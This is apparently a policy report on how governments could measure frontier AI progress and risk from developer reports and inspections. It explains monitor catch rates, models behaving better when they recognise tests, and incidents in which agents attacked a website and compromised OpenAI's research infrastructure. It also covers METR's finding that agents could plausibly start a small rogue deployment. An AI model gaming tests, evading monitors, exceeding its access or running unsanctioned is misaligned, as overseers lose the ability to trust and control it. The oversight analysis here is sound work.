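Developers also ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in a May review that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because Anthropic had asked too few people, framed the questions poorly and offered answer options that were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", a mistake that would shift the result of a 20-person survey by 5 percentage points.

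METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on whether the model could fully automate research, and so overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before then. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and other measures that would give earlier signs of progress.

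OpenAI's November survey avoids some of these problems. It asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The compute answer implies a smaller gain of about 1.3 times, using Tadepalli's formula for research progress. The question is more concrete than asking people how productive they feel, but the trade is hypothetical, so they lose nothing by answering carelessly. Surveys are best used for things that logs don't record, such as who had the main idea.

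### What a block rate can show

A low block rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is weak. If Alder and Birch, the invented companies from earlier, each blocked 21 of every million decisions, about the rate Anthropic reported, readers still couldn't tell whether their agents behaved equally well.

| Per million decisions | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 22 | 200 |
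| Harmful decisions blocked | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless decisions blocked by mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Total blocked | 21 | 21 |
| Harmful decisions missed | 2 | 180 |

Outsiders see the same 21 in both cases. To separate them, each company would have to report two more figures. One is the share of blocks that staff confirm as real misbehaviour. The other is the monitor's catch rate, which a company can measure by running it on staged cases of misbehaviour. Then

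estimated harmful decisions = confirmed blocks ÷ catch rate.

Alder's monitor catches about 91% of harmful decisions, so the estimated total is 20 ÷ 0.91, or about 22. Birch's monitor catches 10%, so the same calculation gives 200. If the staged cases are easier to spot than real misbehaviour, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimate too low.

A trend in the block rate has the same ambiguity, because a company that improves its monitor will block more even if its agents behave as before. The company could run the old and new monitors on the same month of records and publish both results, so that readers can separate the effect of a better monitor from a change in the agents' behaviour. Spending on monitoring can't replace a catch rate. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, OpenAI's monitoring can take about 20% as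 much compute as the work it checks. That indicates serious effort, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour the monitoring finds.

### Safety's share of compute and staff

Anthropic calls its 6% a conservative estimate and points out that some safety research needs many people but little compute. A single week is also a small sample. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute and the company starts a training run that uses another 50, safety's share drops to 4%, even though safety work still uses 6 units. Outsiders have not confirmed the split. METR planned to check it this autumn, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review before METR had reached any conclusions, according to Globaia.

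OpenAI's figure has the opposite weakness, since it gives the growth of safety work but not its size. Staff time on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. If all research had grown by 77%, safety's share would have stayed the same.

Figures on one model can mislead too. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%, though a report on Astra alone would have given the impression of a major slowdown.

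### Misbehaviour scores in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its test results. Many system cards include scores for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user or exceeding permissions. These scores depend on the scenarios, the tools available to the model and how strict the grader is, so Fable 5.2's score of 2.67 on Anthropic's automated test can't be compared with a rival's score on a different test.

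Models that recognise a test may also behave better than they otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the tests it takes for real work and in 1% of those it recognises. If it recognises 20% of tests, its overall score is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%.

If the next version recognises 60%, the score falls to 2.2%. The company would report a drop of about a third, although the model behaves no better in real work.

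Developers could report how often the model recognised a test, and give separate scores for the tests it did and didn't recognise. In this example, the score on unrecognised tests would stay at 4%, showing that nothing had changed. The separation is imperfect because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The tests it doesn't recognise may also present different incentives to misbehave. Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they help only if somebody notices the misbehaviour.

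### Incidents per million actions

Incident counts are useful because they record actual events, and some laws already require developers to report serious incidents. But a count alone is hard to interpret. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a report on AI agents that had attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. The report covers three events in October. A register could count these as three incidents, as one faulty evaluation, or as none if it included only successful attacks. It would also need a rule on whether to attribute incidents to the evaluator or to the company that made the model.

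Severity also matters when counting incidents. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. An unweighted count would treat this incident the same as an agent deleting the wrong file.

Even when developers share definitions, their incident counts are comparable only if they also report how much their agents were used. Suppose Alder reports 12 incidents in 2 billion agent actions and Birch reports 3 in 100 million. Alder has four times as many incidents, but Birch's rate is five times as high, at 0.03 per million actions against Alder's 0.006. Usage also affects comparisons over time. At OpenAI, agent runtime per researcher rose elevenfold, so a fivefold rise in incidents per researcher would mean that incidents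 per agent-hour had fallen by more than half. The public has reason to care about both the count and the rate, since more incidents can do more damage even when each agent has become safer.

A denominator also shows how much a clean record is worth. If a company has seen no incidents in *n* independent actions, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly

3 ÷ n.

After 10 million actions without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million, which is ten times Birch's. The formula assumes that the company would have noticed any incident, so weak monitoring makes the record look better than it is.

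The companies would also have to agree on what counts as an action. If one company's software records each command separately and another's records a whole session as one action, the first will appear to have far fewer incidents per million actions. Agent-hours are easier to define, although a faster agent does more in an hour. Reporting incidents both per million actions and per agent-hour would make it harder to mistake a change in recording software for an improvement in safety.

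None of these safety figures can currently be used to rank Anthropic against OpenAI reliably. Monitoring coverage is the closest to being comparable because it is a simple proportion, but Anthropic's 100% applies only to agents on its most-used platform, and a fair comparison would need to cover every internal agent. For misbehaviour, a single evaluator could run the same scenarios on both companies' models and grade the results the same way. That would remove differences in test design, but the models might still differ in how often they recognised that they were being tested.

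## Turning reported figures into a warning

To turn quarterly reports from every frontier developer into a warning, a government's analysts would have to make the figures comparable, choose a baseline and test whether new figures depart from it. If the figures did depart from it, somebody would then decide how to respond.

### Cleaning and aligning the reports

Analysts have to check that a model's name always refers to the same model. In spring 2026, commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, attributes part of the dispute to two versions of the Anthropic model sharing the same name. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy saved during development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had used the much stronger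 version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April.

Test conditions need the same care. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks, giving every model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do, because they gain the most from larger budgets. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A small fixed budget works for detecting a change of pace but is a poor way to judge how dangerous a model is, so analysts need scores both with and without the limit.

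They also have to correct for the age of the figures:

present value = reported value × 2^(age ÷ doubling time).

Suppose time horizons double every 105 days, and a developer takes 30 days to prepare each quarterly report. Just before the next report arrives, the latest figures are 120 days old, and the present horizon is about 2.2 times the reported one (2^(120 ÷ 105)). If the reported horizon was 10 hours, the best model's horizon is now about 22 hours. If the figures were only 14 days old, the present horizon would be about 10% above the reported one.

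This correction works only while the doubling time stays the same. If it has fallen to 60 days, the best model is at 40 hours, and the corrected estimate of 22 hours is still far too low.

### Choosing a baseline

Epoch AI now fits a straight line to its capability index scores for models that have set a record on release since September 2024. The line rises 14 points a year. For any date, Epoch AI also calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the line predicted 162.0 and the range ran from 158.9 to 166.9. The model scored 162.5, almost exactly on trend.

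The range is wide. On 3 December 2026 the trend line was at 168.8 and the top of the range was at 175.0, so a new model could have been more than five months ahead of the trend without standing out. The line also uses only released models, so it can't show an acceleration that is still inside a company, such as the one METR found at Anthropic.

The baseline can be a curve instead of a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit for those three was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, but several steadily steepening curves did nearly as well. The choice of baseline matters because figures that would set off an alarm against a straight line could be normal against a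 steepening curve. The three measures also lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models intensively. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Analysts can compare a new model with the trend for its own developer or with the trend across all developers. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Naam did both for Mythos and found that it broke Anthropic's trend but not the wider one, because earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and Mythos moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that this comparison is meaningful. If Naam is right, a government that received reports only from Anthropic could have mistaken one company catching up for a jump in the whole field.

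### Three kinds of trigger

A fixed-level trigger calls for action when a score reaches a preset value, whatever the trend. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

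*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, by podcast host Rob Wiblin, gives a good reason to have such triggers. Critics had argued that Mythos was close to the trend on many benchmarks. Wiblin replied that progress along a straight line can still bring a huge jump in practical impact, and that society should respond to a model's absolute ability rather than its lead over other models. For example, a model that is exactly on trend can still be the first one able to break into a bank.

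A change-of-pace trigger compares new figures with the baseline trend. Suppose an index that has been rising by 8 points a year starts to rise by 16. It then gains 4 points a quarter instead of 2, so it moves another 2 points above the baseline trend each quarter. To avoid reacting to noise, analysts set the alarm at a gap of twice the measurement error.

| Quarters since the change | Gap from the old trend | Error of 3 points (alarm at 6) | Error of 1.5 points (alarm at 3) |
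|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | No alarm | No alarm |
| 2 | 4 points | No alarm | Alarm |
| 3 | 6 points | Alarm | Alarm |

Halving the error makes the alarm go off one quarter earlier. These are typical times, since noise can push any single reading up or down. With an error of 3 points, there is about a one in three chance that the alarm still hasn't gone off after three quarters. Noise can also cause false alarms. If errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of readings will exceed the alarm level by chance. A government that checks five developers every quarter makes 20 comparisons a year, so it has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

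The example also leaves out error in the baseline. Epoch AI estimated that its index rose by 8.3 points a year before 2024, but its 90% interval ran from 6 to 11. If the true pace was 11 and analysts used 8, the gap would grow by 3 points a year without any acceleration, and the more sensitive alarm would go off after a year.

With the third kind of trigger, a developer immediately reports a single surprising result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two such results. Researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened any system in use. But these results would hardly have changed a capability index, and a government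 relying on quarterly reports could wait months to learn of a similar attack on a working system.

### How long the 2024 acceleration took to find

Epoch AI found a real change of pace much like the one in the example. It fitted two straight lines that met at a bend to the scores of record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when progress sped up by nearly 90%, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

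By the calculation above, an alarm might have gone off around the end of 2024. METR reported a possible acceleration in time horizons in March 2025, 11 months after the bend. Epoch AI's analysis used data up to December 2025, so it came roughly 20 months after the bend.

The delay arose partly because nobody was yet running such an alarm on a combined index, and partly because there was little data. Only 17 models set a record in those four years, about one a quarter, and a change in trend becomes visible only after several points have followed the new trend. Even with hindsight, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

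Ho and colleagues tested an automatic alarm on simulated benchmark scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. They fitted two lines to the scores and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long.

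The method also raised many false alarms: on average, it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Suppose that one period in ten contains a real doubling and that the method catches every one. Over 100 periods, a government would get 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

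On the historical data, the same method estimated the acceleration at 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold, so it would have missed the change. An estimate with its range of uncertainty would be more useful to a government than a plain yes or no.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The departure from trend was easier to see in hacking. Epoch AI's June 2026 review combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

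Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, meaning how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in discovering flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but the organisations were also searching much harder because Anthropic's programme for defenders came with up to $100 million of free computing. In curl, a code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. An analyst who watched only the vulnerability count could have mistaken the effect of extra spending for a large improvement in the model's ability.

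Epoch AI published its review two months after Anthropic gave the model to the selected organisations. It needed some of that time because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many older tests, and the gap between them became clear only after researchers released harder ones.

AISI had the same trouble with its baseline. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies that the length increases by a factor of 2.8 each year, and the second by a factor of 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because its longest task takes a person 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time.

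AISI also found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. If developers reported only at release, their figures would miss such a jump between versions.

### Forecasts for early 2026

Analysts can also use a baseline to forecast when a model will reach a fixed level. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues did this in early 2025 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, which were based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from ratings to benchmark scores. For each of two benchmarks, they made one forecast for models with simple tools and another for models with the best tools available.

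"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026 models would score 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best ones on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was slightly too high. The two forecasts are far apart because tools can affect scores so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' own simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

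Progress on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was faster than forecast. The central forecast was a score of 66% in January 2026 with the best tools, rising to 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval for the later date that began in April 2026. Epoch AI's review found that Mythos Preview, which selected users received that April, essentially saturated the benchmark. A government that had planned around the central forecast would have been at least eight months late.

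The same method therefore predicted progress a little too early for programming and much too late for the more dangerous skill. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they had fitted them mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning. Their intervals reflected real uncertainty, but some were too wide to plan with. For example, they expected models to match human experts on a test of AI research around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A government can judge from such a forecast roughly when to start testing for an ability, but not when it will need its defences ready.

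### Reporting a single dangerous result

Trends don't help much when a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can, for example, break into power-grid computers. For such cases, O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that can be used for both attack and defence. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing.

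Their process has three roles. A finder, such as a developer, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher, reports the ability to a coordinator, preferably in the government. The coordinator decides how serious the report is and passes it to defenders, who might be a government agency, other AI companies or, for a biological threat, the firms that make DNA to order.

In their worked scenario, a developer finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which verifies the finding and informs the National Security Council. The developer tightens security around the model and restricts its release, and federal agencies then use it to find and patch weaknesses. A year later a hostile state builds an equally capable model, but its attacks achieve little.

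The plan provides extra time only while few outsiders know about the ability or hostile groups can't get a model that has it. A leaked report could shorten the lead time it was meant to protect. The coordinator also has to avoid being overwhelmed by reports, which is why O'Brien and colleagues wanted a common language for describing how serious an ability is.

The United States appears not to have adopted their central recommendation, a coordinator appointed by Congress. The duty to report test results came from Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. When a case much like their scenario arose in 2026, Anthropic organised the response itself. Through its Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix their own weaknesses before these became public. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to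 Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

Glasswing achieved part of the proposal's aim, because defenders got the model before the public did. But the company chose which defenders got it, and after the announcement German banks were still consulting the authorities and security experts about the risks. A public coordinator could have given priority to hospitals or water companies, which matter a great deal to the public but may not be obvious partners for an AI company.

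### What an alert should set in motion

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, set out a way to connect indicators to decisions. It was designed for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but it works for other models too. NTIA's *Recommendations* proposes that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and then act. For each risk, officials would keep one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses prepared in advance. They would have to consider a response if an indicator crossed its threshold, but they would still weigh the technology's benefits before choosing one.

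Applied to reports from frontier developers, such a plan might look like this:

| Alert | Check first | If the alert holds up |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking score reaches a preset level | An outside evaluator repeats the test on the same checkpoint | The developer limits access, and defenders get the model early |
| An index rises faster than its baseline | Analysts try other baselines and ask for scores of internal models | Officials lower the reporting levels and bring forward their preparations |
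| A model breaks a cipher that was thought safe | Independent cryptographers reproduce the attack | A coordinator warns the people who maintain the affected systems before anyone publishes |

The checks have to be quick, and officials should start the less burdensome precautions before the checks are finished. Weak evidence is enough to justify calling in experts or asking a developer to tighten security, because an agency can easily reverse those steps if the alert turns out to be false. Restricting a model's release is much more burdensome, and NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk first.

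The "policymaking runway" is NTIA's term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably withdraw the ability. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's closed model o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of it almost seven months later, in November. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a similar estimate of seven months for the gap between Chinese and American models.

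If a government learns of a new ability from a quarterly report, its information can be 120 days old, which leaves about three of the seven months to respond. Reporting by the developer on the day of discovery would leave nearly all seven.

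## Whether reporting is needed beyond inspection

If inspectors worked inside every frontier developer, a government might not need regular reports. The inspectors could judge how serious a new model's results were on the day they came in. This is a realistic alternative because only a handful of companies build frontier models. In 2026, METR inspected several of them, government testers examined unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host outside evaluators.

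### The case for relying on inspection

Outsiders don't see the calculation behind a reported figure, but an inspector can look at the transcripts, the discarded runs and the disagreements among staff about what a result means. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey that METR later criticised. METR had seen some of this evidence, while the public had only Anthropic's summary.

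Inspectors can also find problems that a company can't report because it doesn't know about them. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Employees of METR and Redwood Research then did the same at OpenAI and found more weaknesses. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. No one could have learned of weaknesses like these from Anthropic's figure of 100% monitoring coverage, even if it was accurate.

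Fixed definitions are also easier to game than an inspector's questions, which can change from one visit to the next. A company that knows months in advance how a government will calculate a figure can work towards a good result. And every report takes up the time of the few researchers who understand the measurements, whom inspectors also need to talk to.

Reports can also reassure people wrongly, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came close to doing so. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a factor just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading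 indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later, and only because an outsider had seen the private version.

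A better reporting rule would have prevented part of this. If Anthropic had been required to publish its central estimate and the range around it, readers would have seen that the true figure could easily be on either side of 2, but they still wouldn't have known whether the estimate was reliable.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's main inspection at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

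Anthropic provided most of what METR asked for. Mowshowitz quotes a long list that includes test scores for internal models, the compute used for different kinds of training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

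METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was confident that training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, because that compute hadn't started to grow faster. This doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, which concerns all the compute researchers use, including for experiments. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the inspection, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. It also gave little weight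 to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The estimate could be too high, because the index consists mostly of easily checked tasks and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if AI is already taking over more of the research. Members of METR's team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

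Outsiders can't settle these disagreements because they can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

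Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster. That would increase the risk METR was investigating. But the redactions also prevent anyone else from updating the estimate. If a government wants to know in February whether Anthropic's pace has doubled again, it needs another inspection or a new disclosure from Anthropic.

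### Whether a routine report would have shown it sooner

The acceleration is much clearer once the unreleased models are included. The Opus 5.5 system card, in September, put it at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it also covered newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these finished training between July and October: what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

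A quarterly report of internal scores would have helped little. The report for the quarter ending 30 June would have been too early to include Model 2. Given 30 days to prepare the next one, Anthropic would have delivered it on 30 October, only six days before METR published.

With a report within two weeks of each model's completion, outsiders would have had a score for Model 2 by mid-August, 12 weeks before METR's assessment, and probably one for Model 3 by mid-October. One extra score might not have been enough to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump at Mythos. But if both new models had been well above the old trend, the single-jump explanation would have been hard to defend.

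In August, Anthropic published Model 2's score on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. This was a strong hint, but three scores on a company's own test don't establish a baseline, and readers had no scores from other companies to compare them with. Model 2's score on a capability index with a long history would have been more useful.

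Anthropic also seems willing to share such scores. It redacted most of METR's other evidence but allowed METR to publish the trend in index scores with the internal models included. Regularly reporting the same scores would therefore give rivals little that Anthropic considers dangerous to publish.

Reported scores for internal models at OpenAI and Google would show whether those companies had also sped up, which METR couldn't determine from inside one company. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

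### Four companies in one format

Inspectors can examine several companies in the same way, as METR did earlier in the year in a pilot covering the month from 16 February. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. They also shared private information on how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast capabilities were advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could use, and then wrote a joint public report that the companies had no right to veto.

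METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it very robust against attempts to shut it down. A company could not have answered this question by reporting a single figure, because the answer depends on how ability, behaviour and security combine.

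The pilot was less useful for comparing the four companies. METR avoided inviting comparisons of their capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor important to its conclusions. It also let each company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the use of its private information, so one that expected to look bad could have dropped out of the report. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these choices. If the law requires reports from a published list of developers, anyone can see when a report is missing.

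The results also became outdated quickly. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, it grows by a factor of about three and a half in eight months. An inspection in March therefore provides little information about the models that exist in November.

### Government testers and embedded evaluators

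The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Developers often submit versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024. The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to join after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

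CAISI's coverage of developers is wide, but participation is voluntary. Companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI cannot demand a model or block its release. A company that found a dangerous ability could legally withhold the model from CAISI.

The UK's AISI also tests models before release. Its results differed between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, showing that testers who examine only an early checkpoint can underestimate the model a company later shares. Even a well-timed test of one model gives little idea of how soon a much stronger one will follow.

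Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by staying inside the company. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would adopt the idea too. McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from this plan but a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

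An evaluator embedded at a developer doesn't have to wait for a quarterly report, so reporting loses much of its speed advantage if the evaluator can pass on what they see. Under the terms of METR's assessment, Anthropic could have redacted the evidence for a sudden acceleration, but not the overall conclusion. Embedded evaluators would need to be able to send the evidence itself to a government office.

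Evaluators would also need common measurements. If one team at Anthropic tracked index scores and another at OpenAI tracked the share of tasks that agents complete, a government couldn't compare their figures. The two teams could agree to collect the same figures by the same rules every quarter, but that would be a common report filled in by evaluators instead of by the companies.

### What reports add

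Saving money is a weak reason to prefer reports over inspection. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or about a dozen full-time staff. CAISI has nearly 200 employees, and METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It is harder to find people with enough expertise, persuade companies to let them in, and get the companies' best-informed researchers to spend time with them.

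The better reasons for reporting are what a government can do with the figures. Analysts can compare one company's change of pace with the rest of the field, and can keep following the same scores after an inspection ends or the inspectors move on. They can also use the figures to decide where to send inspectors next. If a company's scores suddenly rise while its compute and staff numbers barely change, an inspector has good reason to ask about its training methods.

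Reports and inspections have coexisted for decades in banking, where researchers have been able to compare how well each one predicts trouble.

### Evidence from bank supervision

American bank examiners visit banks and give each a CAMEL rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically weak). The name stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Banks also file standard accounts every quarter, which supervisors can analyse without a visit.

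Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested whether inspection ratings or filed accounts better identified banks that would fail. Their statistical model used seven items from the accounts, including capital, overdue loans and income, and they estimated the weight of each item from earlier failures. They used accounts from the end of 1987 to predict failures between April 1988 and March 1990. Of the 9,880 banks studied, 244 failed. The table shows how many of these failures were among the 10% of banks each method ranked weakest.

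| Age of the data behind the examiners' rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by filed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

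Fresh ratings were slightly more accurate than the accounts. But once the sample included ratings based on data from the second quarter, the accounts were clearly more accurate. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) also found that ratings became noticeably less accurate from the second or third quarter after examiners assigned them.

Across all the banks, each method flagged 988. The ratings caught about 181 of the 244 failures and the accounts about 215. Even with the accounts, about 770 flagged banks survived the two years, some perhaps because supervisors stepped in. Supervisors therefore use such models mainly to plan visits. According to *Early warning models for bank supervision*, they use the results to examine weakening banks sooner, identify what to look at, and send more experienced examiners to banks in trouble.

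The last row of the table probably exaggerates the advantage of accounts over inspection. Supervisors had cut back on visits in the early to mid-1980s, especially to banks they believed were sound. Many of the old ratings were therefore probably good ones, which would have made it hard to tell the banks that later failed from the rest.

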